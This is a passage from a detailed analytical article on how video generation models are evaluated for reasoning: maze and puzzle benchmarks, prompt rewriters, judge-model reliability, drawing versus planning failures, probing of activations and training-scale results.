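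WorldReasonBench, which uses questions about each video, measures the process by comparing two groups of them. Wu and colleagues average the accuracy on questions about facts and visual details to get an outcome score, and the accuracy on questions about the order of events and their causes to get a dynamic score. The reasoning gap is the outcome score minus the dynamic score. The main score of the benchmark is

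accuracy^0.8 × dynamic score^0.2

where accuracy covers all questions. Suppose a model answers 60% of the outcome questions and 20% of the dynamic questions correctly, and there are equally many of each. The gap is 40 points and the overall accuracy is 40%. The main score is 0.40^0.8 × 0.20^0.2, or about 35%, so even a very large gap costs the model only five points.

Wu and colleagues also divide the dynamic score by the overall accuracy. The ratio is between 0.71 and 0.91 for the commercial models and between 0.54 and 0.63 for the open ones. They conclude that the open models are weak mainly at dynamics. A low ratio could result from outcome hacking, but it could also result from videos that hardly move. Some of the factual questions are about the initial state, which the model receives as its first frame, so such a video could pass those and fail the questions about events without ever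 reaching the right outcome.

MME-CoF-Pro, another benchmark from 2026, evaluates what its designers call reasoning coherence, and gives models hints in text and pictures.

### When the route is settled

All these measures check the process that a video depicts, but experiments on open models suggest that these models usually do not go through the same process themselves.

Newman and colleagues decoded Wan2.2's provisional guess at the finished video after each of its 40 denoising steps. For each guess, they mapped where the elf goes by counting how many pixels changed in each cell of the maze over the whole clip. They then compared each map with that of the finished video using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the motion is spread over the cells in the same proportions and 0 when there is no overlap. On 163 mazes of 4×4 cells, the similarity averaged 93% after five steps and was almost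 perfect after ten. Videos of the same maze made from different starting noise differed by 68% on this scale, so the guesses after five steps were much closer to their finished videos than separate attempts were to each other.

The map ignores the order in which the elf visits the cells, but two other results support the same conclusion. When the researchers added fresh noise to a provisional guess and let the model finish again, the route changed by at most 25%, so the starting noise seems to determine most of the route. They also had a program score the provisional guesses, using the positions of the elf, the gift and the lakes, and finished only the most promising ones. On 10×10 mazes, at least one of the two selected videos was correct 19.7% of the time, compared with 9.9% for the usual method, which finishes every candidate, given the same amount of computation. Selecting guesses this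 way works only if the early route carries over into the finished video.

*Learning via Self-Consistency for Diffusion-based Video Reasoning* (2026) uses the same property to save computation. The method stops at an early step, reads the answer from the provisional video (such as which cells a path crosses), and combines the answers from several attempts. If a full attempt takes 40 steps, stopping eight attempts at step 10 cuts the total from 320 steps to 80.

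For other tasks, the solution may take longer to settle. He and colleagues found that the visible solution almost never changes from wrong to right. Only two of their 702 comparisons between checkpoints showed such a change, both within the first four steps, though correct solutions were rare, so there was little chance of seeing many. But the solution often switched from one wrong answer to another between steps 10 and 20, which is hard to reconcile with a route that is almost fixed by step 10. The difference probably comes from the tasks. The 93% figure is for very small mazes, and Newman and colleagues found that it was better to wait until step 10 or 15 before judging larger ones.

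Wang and colleagues proposed chain-of-steps after finding that the model's early guesses show several routes at once. In 72% of 200 examples they inspected, the model first showed several candidate solutions, side by side or on top of each other, and then dropped all but one. The others were mostly simpler tasks in which the model went straight to a solution. They interpret the narrowing as a search in which the model explores options and prunes the bad ones.

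A simpler explanation is that the model is averaging. Training penalises the squared error of the model's prediction, so the best prediction is an average of all the clean clips that fit the noisy input. Early in denoising, many clips fit, and an average of clips with different routes shows several faint routes at once, whether or not the model compares them. Wang and colleagues reply that ordinary blur has no meaningful structure, while these candidates are sensible solutions, and that a model with extra training on reasoning tasks produces more of them. But an average of sensible videos would also contain sensible routes, so their reply does not rule out averaging.

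These findings are compatible with early settling, because several routes can be visible in the first few steps even if the starting noise already favours one of them. Wang and colleagues also found that noise did the most damage at around steps 20 to 30. Their explanation is that the model has almost finished pruning by then, so the noise destroys a nearly complete solution. That would happen regardless of when the model chose its route, so the result doesn't show that the decision comes late.

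### What the frames can and cannot show

A video with an invalid step is not a valid solution. If the dot crosses a wall, the video has not solved the maze, whatever happened inside the model. That is reason enough to check the steps, especially if someone wants to use the video as a plan, for example for a robot.

A valid sequence of steps does not show how the model found it. If the dot in a maze video goes down a dead end, turns round and then reaches the goal, the model may have settled the whole path, including the detour, in the first few denoising steps, even though the video looks like trial and error. If the dot goes straight to the goal, several routes may have been visible in the early denoising steps before the model settled on one.

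The same caution applies to failures. Li and colleagues conclude from outcome hacking that the models have the knowledge to reach the goal but struggle to show the reasoning process faithfully. In a maze, however, the goal is visible from the start, so a model can draw the dot at the goal without ever having found a route.

To learn how a model arrives at a route, researchers have to examine its intermediate states or alter them, as Newman and colleagues did by adding fresh noise. Outsiders can do this only with open models such as Wan2.2, HunyuanVideo-1.5 and LTX-2.3. Commercial models such as Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 return only the finished clip, so there is no comparable evidence about when during generation their solutions become fixed.

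## How much of the score comes from the text prompt

Many commercial video services use a language model, called a prompt rewriter, to expand the user's prompt before generating the video. This helps in ordinary use because detailed prompts usually produce better videos. In a reasoning benchmark, however, the rewriter may solve the problem, so that the video model only has to draw the answer.

Wiedemer and colleagues suspect that the prompt rewriter solved their Sudoku. The puzzle has a 4×4 grid, and its second row has a 1 and a 2 between two blanks. If the rewriter sees the picture, it can work out that the blanks are 3 and 4 and tell the generator where to write them. The generator must still draw legible digits in the right cells, but it doesn't need to know the rules of Sudoku. Veo 3 succeeded in eight of twelve attempts.

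### Testing a language model on its own

Wiedemer and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro as a stand-in for the rewriter, and it could not reliably solve robot navigation, mazes or symmetrical patterns from the starting pictures. They tried to make the mazes easier by marking the start and goal as squares on a regular grid, and told Gemini to think step by step before listing the cells on its route. If the rewriter is no better at reading mazes than Gemini, it cannot have reliably supplied correct routes.

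Even an unreliable rewriter can raise the score when a study counts the best of ten attempts. Suppose a rewriter finds the right route one time in ten, independently on each attempt. At least one of ten prompts would then contain the right route 65% of the time, so a generator that only followed directions could reach a pass@10 of 65%. A rewriter can also help without solving the task, for example by adding that walls are solid or that the camera stays still.

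The check covered only three tasks. In the animal line-up task, a language model that rewrites the prompt could count the animals and add the number. Veo 2 ran through the same service and scored about as well as guessing, so any such number was not enough on its own for a good score. A rewriter that two generators share cannot by itself explain the difference between their scores.

This check needs repeating as language models improve, as do the text-only baselines for questions about clips. A failure by Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 is weak evidence that a rewriter built on a language model from late 2026 would also fail.

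### Switching the rewriter off

Tong, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking with Video*, ran a more direct test. Their benchmark, VideoThinkBench, contains visual puzzles and a second group of tasks from text and image benchmarks such as GSM8K and MMMU. In the second group, the generator receives the problem as text in the prompt and as a picture, and must write out the solution in the video and speak the final answer on the soundtrack. GPT-4o compares the last frame and a transcript of the audio with the correct answer.

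Sora 2's spoken answers were correct for 98.9% of the GSM8K problems, 92.0% of the harder maths problems in MATH-500, and 69.2% of the MMMU questions. To test for memorisation, Tong and colleagues made new maths problems with the same structure and different numbers, and Sora 2 scored 100.0% and 91.0% on them. It was therefore probably not repeating memorised answers, but the test can't rule out that a prompt rewriter solved the problems.

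The written solutions were much worse than the answers. Tong and colleagues read 115 of them, all for problems that Sora 2 had answered correctly in both picture and sound. Only 16 were completely correct, and 50 were unreadable or had faulty logic. In those 50 cases, the working on the screen is unlikely to have produced the right answer.

Outsiders could not switch off any rewriter inside Sora 2, so Tong and colleagues turned to Wan 2.5, which has a setting for it.

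| Problem set | Last frame correct, rewriter off | Last frame correct, rewriter on | Audio correct, rewriter off | Audio correct, rewriter on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.0% | 78.4% | 0.0% | 31.9% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.0% | 74.1% | 0.0% | 50.0% |
| MMMU (questions with pictures) | 2.0% | 47.0% | 0.0% | 14.0% |

Wan 2.5 almost never answered correctly without its prompt rewriter. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that guessed and wrote its guess legibly would be right about a quarter of the time. Wan 2.5 scored far below that without the rewriter, so it apparently did not produce a recognisable answer at all. The rewriter may therefore have supplied both the solution and a description of how to present it. Tong and colleagues show an example in which it turned a problem into explicit solution steps, so it supplied at least some solutions. Testing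 a rewriter that described the layout of the answer but did not solve the problem would separate the two kinds of help.

Tong and colleagues speculate that Sora 2's answers to these problems also came from a rewriter. Nobody can now test this, because Sora 2 is no longer available.

A prompt rewriter probably contributed less to Sora 2's scores on the visual puzzles. Sora 2 solved 13.3% of the mazes, while GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved none, so a rewriter of similar ability could hardly have supplied the routes. On puzzles that require judging geometry by eye, such as finding the point that a reflected ray passes through, Sora 2 scored 40.2% and the best of the three language models scored 35.1%. Sora 2's average of 49.8% over the whole benchmark therefore combines tasks that a rewriter could have solved with tasks that it probably could not.

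### Sora 2's lead on VIPER

VIPER has the same mixture. Its symbolic group contains maths problems, knowledge questions and questions that combine text with a picture, and the model must show valid working as well as the answer. Li and colleagues found that Sora 2 solved 58.3% of this group and Veo 3.1 solved 13.3%, while the other four models solved none. They attribute Sora 2's result to its ability to draw text and to reason.

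Because VIPER's overall score averages six groups, this one group can decide the ranking. The last column of the table below gives the average of the other five.

| Model | Symbolic group | Overall score | Average without the symbolic group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | 58.3% | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| Veo 3.1 | 13.3% | 20.3% | 21.7% |
| Wan 2.6 | 0.0% | 18.6% | 22.3% |
| Seedance 1.5 | 0.0% | 9.5% | 11.4% |

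Without the symbolic group, Sora 2 falls from first to third. It is also strong in structural reasoning, which includes puzzles that a language model could help with too.

A rewriter is unlikely to be the whole explanation. With its rewriter on, Wan 2.5 wrote the right final answer to most GSM8K problems, but the newer Wan 2.6 scored zero on VIPER's symbolic tasks. The generator still has to draw several lines of legible, correct working, and Sora 2 seems to have been much better at this than the others.

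Sora 2's 58.3% is also surprisingly high, given that Tong and colleagues found completely correct working in only 14% of the correct answers they read. But the two studies used different problems, and Tong and colleagues counted solutions with small writing errors separately. VIPER's judge model was given only one frame a second and may have missed such errors.

### Changing the wording

The user's own wording affects the score even if no rewriter solves the task. Wiedemer and colleagues asked Veo 3 to mirror a coloured pattern, using ten prompts that called for the same result. They tried each prompt on 25 recognisable shapes, such as hearts and letters, and 25 random patterns. The table shows four of the prompts, shortened.

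| Prompt | Shapes completed | Random patterns completed |
|---|---|---|
| Instantly reflect the pattern along the central, vertical axis without modifying the existing part | 48% | 68% |
| Fill in the cells of the right half one by one to complete the pattern | 32% | 12% |
| Create a static, smooth, realistic animation completing the pattern | 12% | 4% |
| A timelapse of a professional pixel artist drawing a symmetrical pattern | 8% | 20% |

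The best and worst prompts differ by 40 percentage points on the shapes and 64 on the random patterns. Some of the difference is luck, because with only 25 items, the best and worst of ten equally good prompts would still typically differ by about 27 points. But the same three prompts scored highest on both sets of patterns, so the wording matters.

On random patterns, asking for the cells one by one worked much worse than asking for an instant reflection. This counts somewhat against the idea that frames serve as reasoning steps, although the two prompts also differ in other ways. For mazes, however, Wiedemer and colleagues recommend asking for step-by-step movement.

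Across all ten prompts, Veo 3 completed an average of 27% of the shapes and 29% of the random patterns, far below its best results. Wiedemer and colleagues describe their main scores as best-effort estimates with carefully chosen prompts. That is reasonable for testing what a model can do at all, but it makes models hard to compare. Another model tested with prompts that suit Veo may look worse than it is, and a benchmark with one fixed wording may rank models partly by how well that wording suits them.

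### Giving the generator the rules or the solution

Researchers can also test the effect of the prompt by adding help to it. The mildest help is stating the rules, which VIPER's prompts normally leave out. When Li and colleagues added them, Veo 3.1's overall score rose from 20.3% to 22.7%. Its score rose from 20.0% to 31.3% on structural tasks but fell from 41.0% to 37.6% on planning tasks, a drop small enough to be chance. Unstated rules therefore explain some of the failures on structural tasks, but few of the failures overall.

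He et al. went further and put the whole solution in the prompt. For a 4×4 maze, the prompt listed the moves "down, down, right, right, right, down". They tested HunyuanVideo-1.5, Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.7 this way on seven VGI-Bench tasks. They chose these models because each is either open or has a setting for prompt enhancement, which reduces the risk that a hidden rewriter changes the prompt. Scores rose for some models, mostly the commercial ones, but the gains were limited, and HunyuanVideo-1.5 gained very little.

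They say the gain is small because some solutions, such as untangling a rope, are hard to describe precisely in words, and because the generators often fail to carry out even a precise description. An ordinary rewriter, which may get the solution wrong, probably helps even less on such tasks than a complete and correct solution does.

In *MME-CoF-Pro*, Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026) found larger gains on one kind of task. Their benchmark has 303 items, each with a list of steps that a correct video must show. The score is the share of these steps that a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, finds in the video. They ran every item with and without a text hint describing the key steps. The table shows the results for all 16 categories combined and for visual tracing, which includes mazes.

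| Model | All items, no hint | Change with text hint | Visual tracing, no hint | Change with text hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 55.9 | +4.2 | 45.5 | +24.0 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 55.9 | +3.4 | 49.8 | +17.5 |
| Sora 2 | 49.9 | +7.4 | 49.7 | +21.9 |
| Seedance 1.0 Fast | 37.5 | +3.1 | 36.0 | +12.2 |
| Seedance 1.0 Pro | 35.7 | +2.6 | 35.7 | +7.5 |
| Cosmos-Predict2 | 28.6 | +7.9 | 27.9 | +4.1 |
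| Kling 2.1 | 13.8 | −0.4 | 19.5 | −0.1 |

Part of the contrast with VGI-Bench probably comes from the scoring. The hints describe the kind of steps the judge looks for, and a video earns credit for each step it shows. In one example, the model followed the instruction to move an elf by adding a second elf to the scene. Such a video can show the required movement without depicting a valid solution.

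Qi and colleagues conclude that text hints improve the steps but make videos less consistent. Their averages support the second claim only weakly, since consistency changed by at most 2.4 points for any model and rose for two of the seven. Small changes in the step scores are also uncertain, because the researchers checked the scores against human judgments on only ten videos and found a rank correlation of 0.61.

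Eight categories were also tested with hints, such as boxes and arrows, drawn on the first frame. The effect was mixed, and some models treated the arrow as an object in the scene. Veo 3.1's average gain of 10.8 points may be unreliable, because its scores without hints are identical to those of Seedance 1.0 Fast in six of the eight categories, which suggests a copying error in the table.

More detailed hints did not reliably raise scores. Qi and colleagues gave Sora 2 more and more arrows or instructions for a game in which a character crosses a frozen lake, and generated ten videos at each stage. Most scores were above the 0.23 that Sora 2 reached without hints, but they went up and down as the hints became more detailed.

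In *From Evaluation to Enhancement*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) built Vid-PRE, a prompt rewriter designed for reasoning tasks. It is a version of the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B that receives the first frame and the user's instruction, writes out its reasoning and then produces a short prompt for the generator. They trained it on about 20,000 examples, keeping only those that an evaluator with access to the right outcome rated at least 4 out of 5. They then used reinforcement learning on 1,500 prompts from ten difficult tasks. The rewards depended only on the text of the prompt, so training required no videos and did not tie the rewriter to one generator.

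Several generators scored substantially higher on VWG-Bench when Vid-PRE rewrote their prompts, according to the researchers who built the 380-item benchmark. They conclude that generators fail mainly because an ordinary prompt does not spell out the rules and the goal. He et al. found that generators often fail even when the prompt does spell them out. Both findings could be right for different tasks. VWG-Bench includes arithmetic, Sudoku and questions about social customs, where a few words can contain the answer. Words help much less when the task is to untangle a rope. The higher scores with Vid-PRE measure the rewriter and generator together.

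### Showing the generator an example

Some instructions are hard to follow without an example. In November 2026, Hochlehnert and colleagues tested whether Gemini Omni 1.1 and Seedance 2.5 could learn from in-context examples, which are solved cases supplied with the request. The models' weights do not change.

Their first task was a deliberately odd colour change. The new red value of each pixel is 255 minus its old blue value, green stays the same, and the new blue value is the old red value shifted by half the scale. The prompt stated the rule in full, with or without examples. They measured the result's error against the correct picture as a percentage of the error from leaving the picture unchanged.

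Without examples, Omni 1.1 did worse than leaving the picture unchanged in almost every format tested. The formats differed in how they arranged the examples, for instance as separate files or in a grid. Adding a single example reduced the error in 31 of 32 formats for still pictures.

A changed picture alone helped nearly as much as a pair of pictures from before and after the change, although nobody could work out the rule from it. Hochlehnert and colleagues infer that the example showed the model what kind of result the prompt called for. The model may also have lowered its error by copying the example's overall colours without applying the rule exactly. Either way, the failures without examples do not show that the model could not apply the rule, because it may not have understood what the result should look like.

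This explanation fits the reasoning tasks less well. On 9×9 hedge mazes, Omni 1.1's error fell gradually as examples were added, and the improvement over no examples was statistically significant only with five. Across 50 tasks from VBVR-Pro, examples reduced the error only slightly, and the difference could be due to chance. If the models had merely misunderstood the required format, a single example should have helped much more.

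Extra examples can also lower scores. The models sometimes mixed the layouts of several examples, and a grid of examples leaves fewer pixels for the problem. On a task that requires applying a stated rule seven times to a grid of cells, Seedance 2.5 did best with one example and got worse with more. A benchmark that adds examples for every model should report the score at each number of examples, including zero.

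### Attributing a score

To find out how much of a maze score comes from the generator, a benchmark builder could work through these steps:

1. Record whether the rewriter was on, off or unknown for each model. If the service has a switch, run the mazes both ways and save the rewritten prompts where possible.
2. Give a strong current language model the same pictures and ask it for the route as a list of moves. Allow it as many attempts as the generator gets, and note which mazes it solves.
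3. Write several versions of the prompt, including one that states every rule. Choose between them on separate mazes, or report the average and range over all of them for every model.
4. State whether the score belongs to the generator or to the whole system. If the rewriter was on or its status is unknown, the score belongs to the system.

Comparing results maze by maze is more informative than comparing totals. In an invented example with 50 mazes, the language model alone solves 15.

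| Mazes | Number | Solved with the rewriter on | Solved with the rewriter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The language model solves them | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| The language model does not solve them | 35 | 8 | 8 |
| All | 50 | 20 | 11 |

With the rewriter on, the system solves 80% of the mazes that the language model can solve and 23% of the others. With the rewriter off, the generator does no better on the first group than on the second, so the nine extra solutions probably come from the rewriter and not from easier mazes. The builder should report 22% for the generator alone and 40% for the system.

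## Separating reasoning failures from picture failures

Even when the prompt contributes nothing, a score on a video benchmark depends on both working out the solution and drawing it. A grader may pass a sharp, smooth maze video in which the dot goes through a wall, which makes the model look better at reasoning than it is. A model may also find the right route but fail because it redraws the walls on the way, which makes it look worse at reasoning than it is.

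### Good-looking videos with wrong answers

Benchmarks for picture quality do not test whether a video reaches the right answer. *VBench* (2023) splits quality into 16 dimensions and scores each with its own prompts and method. Some dimensions measure the video alone, such as flicker, smoothness of movement and whether a subject keeps its identity. Others measure how well the video matches the prompt, such as whether objects are in the right positions relative to each other. *VBench++* (2024) adds tests of trustworthiness. In a maze video, a dot that glides steadily through a wall would score well on flicker and smoothness, and none of the 16 dimensions tests whether it follows the rules of the maze.

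VWG-Bench, by Luo and colleagues, scores quality and correctness separately. Gemini 3.0 Pro rates each video from 1 to 5 on five criteria. Video quality covers faults such as jitter and flicker. Progress consistency measures whether the moving parts develop logically while the background stays the same. Rule following covers unstated rules, such as that solid objects do not pass through each other. The last two criteria are whether the intermediate steps appear in order and whether the final frame shows the required result.

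| Model | Video quality | Final result | Rule following | Progress consistency | Intermediate steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 3.54 | 3.05 | 3.95 | 3.78 | 3.45 |
| Sora 2 | 3.45 | 2.98 | 3.79 | 3.68 | 3.32 |
| Kling 2.5 Turbo Pro | 2.95 | 2.78 | 3.38 | 3.12 | 2.62 |
| Wan2.6-Flash | 2.73 | 2.62 | 3.23 | 2.92 | 2.50 |
| Wan2.5 | 2.70 | 2.56 | 3.14 | 2.86 | 2.48 |
| Wan2.2 | 2.32 | 1.98 | 1.56 | 2.33 | 2.45 |

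Luo and colleagues' averages only partly support their conclusion that current models render well but struggle with rules and logic. All five commercial models scored higher on rule following than on video quality, and only the open Wan2.2 scored much lower on it. The drop is clearer in the final result, where Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 scored about half a point lower than on video quality. The averages may hide bigger failures on particular tasks, such as Sudoku. It is also unclear whether a 3 for quality is as good as a 3 for rule following.

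The criteria may not be fully independent either, since the six models rank in the same order on all five. Vid-PRE rewrites prompts to improve reasoning, but when it rewrote them for Wan2.6-Flash, the video quality score rose by 0.55 and the final result score by only 0.40. Clearer instructions may produce cleaner videos, and the judge may also give correct videos higher marks for quality. Three human experts rated 200 videos on the same criteria, and Gemini's ratings correlated with theirs least on video quality (0.69) and most on the final result (0.80).

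WorldReasonBench has one score based on questions about each video and another based on overall ratings. The rating score is 40% reasoning, 30% consistency over time and 30% visual appeal. In the group of tasks about human behaviour, Kling had the highest rating score of all the models, 87.2 out of 100, but the lowest question score of the five commercial ones, 32.5. Appearance alone cannot explain this, because even with full marks for consistency and appeal, Kling would have needed 68 out of 100 for reasoning to reach 87.2. The same model, Qwen3.5-27B, produced both scores, so it apparently rated the reasoning highly when it judged whole videos but detected errors when it answered specific questions.

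The questions may also be too strict. One prompt asks what the characters in a picture will do next, and a sensible video may differ from the expected answer. The size of the gap also depends on which cases are included. In a more detailed table from Wu and colleagues, where coverage varies between models, Kling has a rating of 73.5 and a question score of 39.6 for the same group, and these are no longer the highest rating and the lowest question score.

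*MMGR* (Cai, Qiu et al., 2025) compared video, image and language models on 1,853 items. Video models did best on tasks about everyday physics, where Sora 2 scored 76% on basic physical interactions and 64% on sports. All the video models scored 0% on Sudoku. But programs graded the Sudoku, while a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded the physics. The judge agreed with people on only 65% of a sample of Veo 3's videos. The higher scores on physics could therefore come partly from the judge accepting videos because they look plausible.

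The judge did much worse on pictures of routes through buildings. On one of these tasks, it passed 85% of Nano Banana Pro's images but agreed with people on only 22% of the sampled ones. If the sample was typical and the 22% refers to final verdicts, people would have passed at most 37%. Cai and colleagues advise caution about exact rankings on these tasks. The finding that image models beat video models at navigation is also doubtful. The judge agreed with people on 75% of Veo 3's videos for the same task, so it was probably more lenient with the images.

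### Right answers that the model cannot draw

Li and colleagues describe several ways in which faulty drawing spoils answers on VIPER. In what they call editing leakage, the model changes parts of the picture that should stay the same. It may alter the background, add unrelated objects or change the conditions of the puzzle. Garbled text makes written working unreadable, so a video can fail even when its result is right. In a stop failure, the video reaches a correct answer but continues and can spoil it.

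When a wall changes in a video of a dot moving through a maze, it is often unclear whether the change is a drawing error. If a wall far from the route fades out, the model probably just failed to keep the picture stable. If the wall directly in front of the dot disappears, its disappearance also opens a route. A program that only checks whether the walls have changed would treat both cases alike.

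A program can check a route only if the video model keeps the dot, the walls and the goal recognisable. VBVR's scorers depend on this, so a video can lose all its marks because the goal changed colour, even if the route was perfect. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* acknowledges that fully separating reasoning from the ability to generate good pictures remains an open problem.

Comparing different kinds of model on the same problems can narrow down the cause of a failure. The table shows some results from Cai and colleagues, who count an answer as correct only if it meets every criterion.

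| Task | Veo 3, video | Nano Banana Pro, picture | Gemini 3 Pro, text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 3.7% | 9.2% | 59.3% |
| Sudoku | 0.0% | 7.0% | 63.8% |
| Maths problems | 10.6% | 72.7% | 74.1% |

Google built Nano Banana Pro on Gemini 3 Pro, so the last two columns compare related models. They score almost the same on maths problems, which shows that a generator can put a worked solution into a picture. On Sudoku, Nano Banana Pro solves far fewer puzzles than Gemini 3 Pro does in text. It may fail to use Gemini 3 Pro's solving ability, or it may work out the right digits but put them in the wrong cells.

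The results do not show which of these happened in Veo 3. Gemini's success shows that the problems are solvable, but not that Veo found a solution and failed to draw it. To test that, a researcher has to give the generator the solution and see whether it can draw it.

### Plain drawings or realistic scenes

VBVR uses simple synthetic scenes because textures, camera movement and familiar footage can affect a score without testing reasoning. Coloured dots on a plain grid remove most of these distractions.

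VGI-Bench (He et al.) argues that generators learned mostly from natural images, so a line drawing may cause failures unrelated to reasoning. To test this, the paper uses line-art versions of realistic tasks, including the maze and the Tower of Hanoi, that keep the structure of each puzzle. With line art, the generated videos more often lost coherence or broke the rules. The model ranking also changed noticeably, especially among open models.

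This is good evidence that style affects scores, but it does not show that the realistic ranking is closer to the models' reasoning ability. Realistic scenes also require other skills. In the VGI-Bench maze, for instance, a model that is good at animating cars may score higher for that reason alone. Realistic scenes are also harder to grade. And line art is more familiar in some tasks than in others, because many of the mazes and Sudoku grids on the internet are line drawings.

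Style may matter less for the leading commercial models. Seedance 2.0, Kling 3.0 and Veo 3.1 rank in that order on both VGI-Bench and VBVR-Pro, which uses plain scenes. But three models would rank in the same order by chance one time in six, and the two benchmarks differ in their tasks and grading.

A high score on plain scenes is evidence that a model can follow a puzzle's rules when the scene contains little else. It doesn't show that the model could do the same in a photograph of a kitchen, which matters for using generated videos to plan a robot's movements. A high score on realistic scenes is better evidence for that use, provided the grading is reliable. A low score on either kind of scene is ambiguous, because the model may have reasoned wrongly or mishandled the picture. If a model reliably solves a puzzle in one style but fails the same puzzle in the other, the puzzle's logic is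 probably not the cause.

### Looking inside the model

Another approach is to check whether a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while generating, contain information missing from its videos. Researchers do this with a probe, a small program trained to predict a fact from the activations.

*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath et al., 2026) tested whether linear probes could tell physically possible videos from impossible ones using the activations of three open video generators, Wan, LTX and CogVideoX. The clips came from two benchmarks, IntPhys and InfLevel, which pair possible videos with impossible ones, such as a video in which an object vanishes or changes shape. A generator normally turns noise into a video, so it has no internal states for an existing clip. The researchers therefore ran the process backwards, from the compressed clip to noise in 100 steps,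 and recorded the activations of every layer along the way. They trained the probes, which can only compute a weighted sum of the activations, on 60% of the clips and tested them on the rest.

With the input halfway between clip and noise, probes on the smallest Wan model averaged 81.3% accuracy across its layers, and the best layer reached 88.9%. Probes on V-JEPA 2, a model trained to predict missing parts of videos, averaged 71.4%. In a separate test with simulated clips of a thrown ball, linear probes recovered the ball's starting position almost perfectly and explained at least 88% of the variation in its starting velocity.

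Probes on the compressed clip, before it entered the generator, scored 50%, no better than guessing. The clip must still contain the information in some form, because a decoder can turn it back into a video in which a person would see the object vanish. Esmati and colleagues conclude that the signal is absent from the compressed clip and emerges inside the generator, but it would be more accurate to say that the generator makes the signal readable to a linear probe.

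They argue that generators encode physical knowledge even when their videos break physical laws. But their evidence that generators break these laws comes mainly from other studies, so they did not show a model generating a scene incorrectly while its activations contain the right physics for that scene. There are also good reasons a probe might find information that never appears in a video.

Recognising an impossible event can be easier than generating a possible one. A generator being probed is given a finished clip that already shows whether an object vanishes, but when it makes a video it has to produce that outcome itself. Similarly, many people can tell that a drawing of a bicycle is wrong without being able to draw one correctly.

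The probe learns from labelled examples which patterns in the activations to use, and the generator may not use those patterns. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) makes the general point that linear probes measure what a fixed readout can decode, not what the model uses or contains.

Esmati and colleagues partly tested what information Wan uses by adding noise to one layer at a time while it generated videos, then using the probes to measure how much less plausible the videos became. Noise did the most harm in the first nine of the 30 layers, although the probes worked best around layer 22. The information that is easiest to read may therefore not be what most affects the video. But noise in the early layers may damage the whole picture, so the result is weak evidence about physics in particular.

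The results also depend on the method and the choice of probe. When the researchers ran the process backwards in 20 steps instead of 100, probe accuracy fell from 82% to 57%, even though the video they rebuilt from the noise still looked right. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* reports that on Minimal Video Pairs, linear probes on the V-JEPA models got 43% to 48% of the pairs right, small neural networks got 72% to 88%, and probes that could compare different moments got over 93%. The generator LTX-Video showed a similar pattern. A weak probe can miss information in the activations, while a strong one may compute the answer itself. A picture of a maze contains everything needed to find the route, so a strong enough probe could solve the maze from activations that encode only the picture.

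### Testing the same mazes in two styles

Outsiders can probe only open models, but a test that varies the input and compares the finished videos works with any generator. For the 9×9 maze, it could go like this:

1. Generate 50 mazes with a program and make two versions of each, a line drawing and a realistic scene. Have a person check that the walls match.
2. Run the ordinary task on both versions, with prompts that differ only in the names of the objects.
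3. Run a drawing-only control on both versions. Draw the correct route on the first frame as a thin line and tell the model to move the dot or car along it.
4. Give separate scores for whether the scene stays intact, whether the route is legal and reaches the goal, and how good the video looks. Do not average them.
5. Compare the results maze by maze.

A drawn route works better for the control than a written list of moves, because video generators often fail to carry out even a complete written solution. A few trial runs should show whether the model treats the line as an object in the scene, as some models do with arrows.

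A judge should rate how the video looks in a separate call, without seeing the task. Wu and colleagues found that scoring reasoning, consistency and appeal in separate calls did not bring their judge closer to human preferences. But those preferences were based on a mixture of all three, so the finding does not show that a judge can score the three independently in a single call.

Here are invented results for one generator:

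| Result on each maze | Realistic scenes | Line drawings |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with and without the drawn route | 16 | 8 |
| Solved only with the drawn route | 24 | 12 |
| Solved only without the drawn route | 2 | 2 |
| Not solved in either run | 8 | 28 |

The model solves 18 of the 50 realistic mazes and 10 of the 50 line drawings when no route is drawn in the maze. When a route is drawn, the model can follow it in 40 of the realistic mazes but only 20 of the line drawings. Among the mazes where it can follow a drawn route, it solves 16 realistic mazes and 8 line drawings without that help, which is 40% in both styles. The difference between the two scores therefore comes from how well the model draws in each style, and there is no sign that it plans better in one of them.

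The mazes the model solves only with the drawn route are the best evidence of failed planning, though some of these failures may be bad luck, so each run needs several attempts. The 28 line drawings it fails in both runs are not evidence about planning either way, because the model might have been unable to show the right route even if it had found one. The builder should report these mazes as inconclusive or replace them with mazes that have shorter routes until the model passes the control.

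## What training on benchmark-like tasks shows

Researchers can use a fixed, hand-made benchmark of 120 items only to test a model, because training on those items would leave none for the test. A program that generates items can supply enough for both training and testing. Researchers can then train a model on some types of task and test it on new instances of those types (in-domain) and on types it wasn't trained on (out-of-domain).

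Suppose a model trains on thousands of generated 9×9 mazes. Its score on new mazes shows whether it learned more than the solutions to the mazes it trained on. Word problems with new names and numbers test language models in the same way. If the model never trained on sliding-block puzzles, its score on them shows whether training on mazes helps with another kind of puzzle.

### VBVR's scaling study

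*A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* trained the open model Wan2.2 on up to 500,000 of VBVR's generated examples. It used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The table shows the model's scores on VBVR-Bench.

| Training examples | Overall | In-domain | Out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.371 | 0.412 | 0.329 |
| 100,000 | 0.623 | 0.701 | 0.545 |
| 200,000 | 0.689 | 0.767 | 0.611 |
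| 300,000 | 0.682 | 0.763 | 0.601 |
| 400,000 | 0.682 | 0.771 | 0.593 |
| 500,000 | 0.685 | 0.760 | 0.610 |

All of the overall gain came from the first 200,000 examples, and the later differences are small enough to be noise. The VBVR team interpret the out-of-domain gain as an early sign of emergent generalisation. That gain is large (0.281, compared with 0.348 in-domain), but nothing in the table suggests a sudden new ability, because both scores rose and levelled off together.

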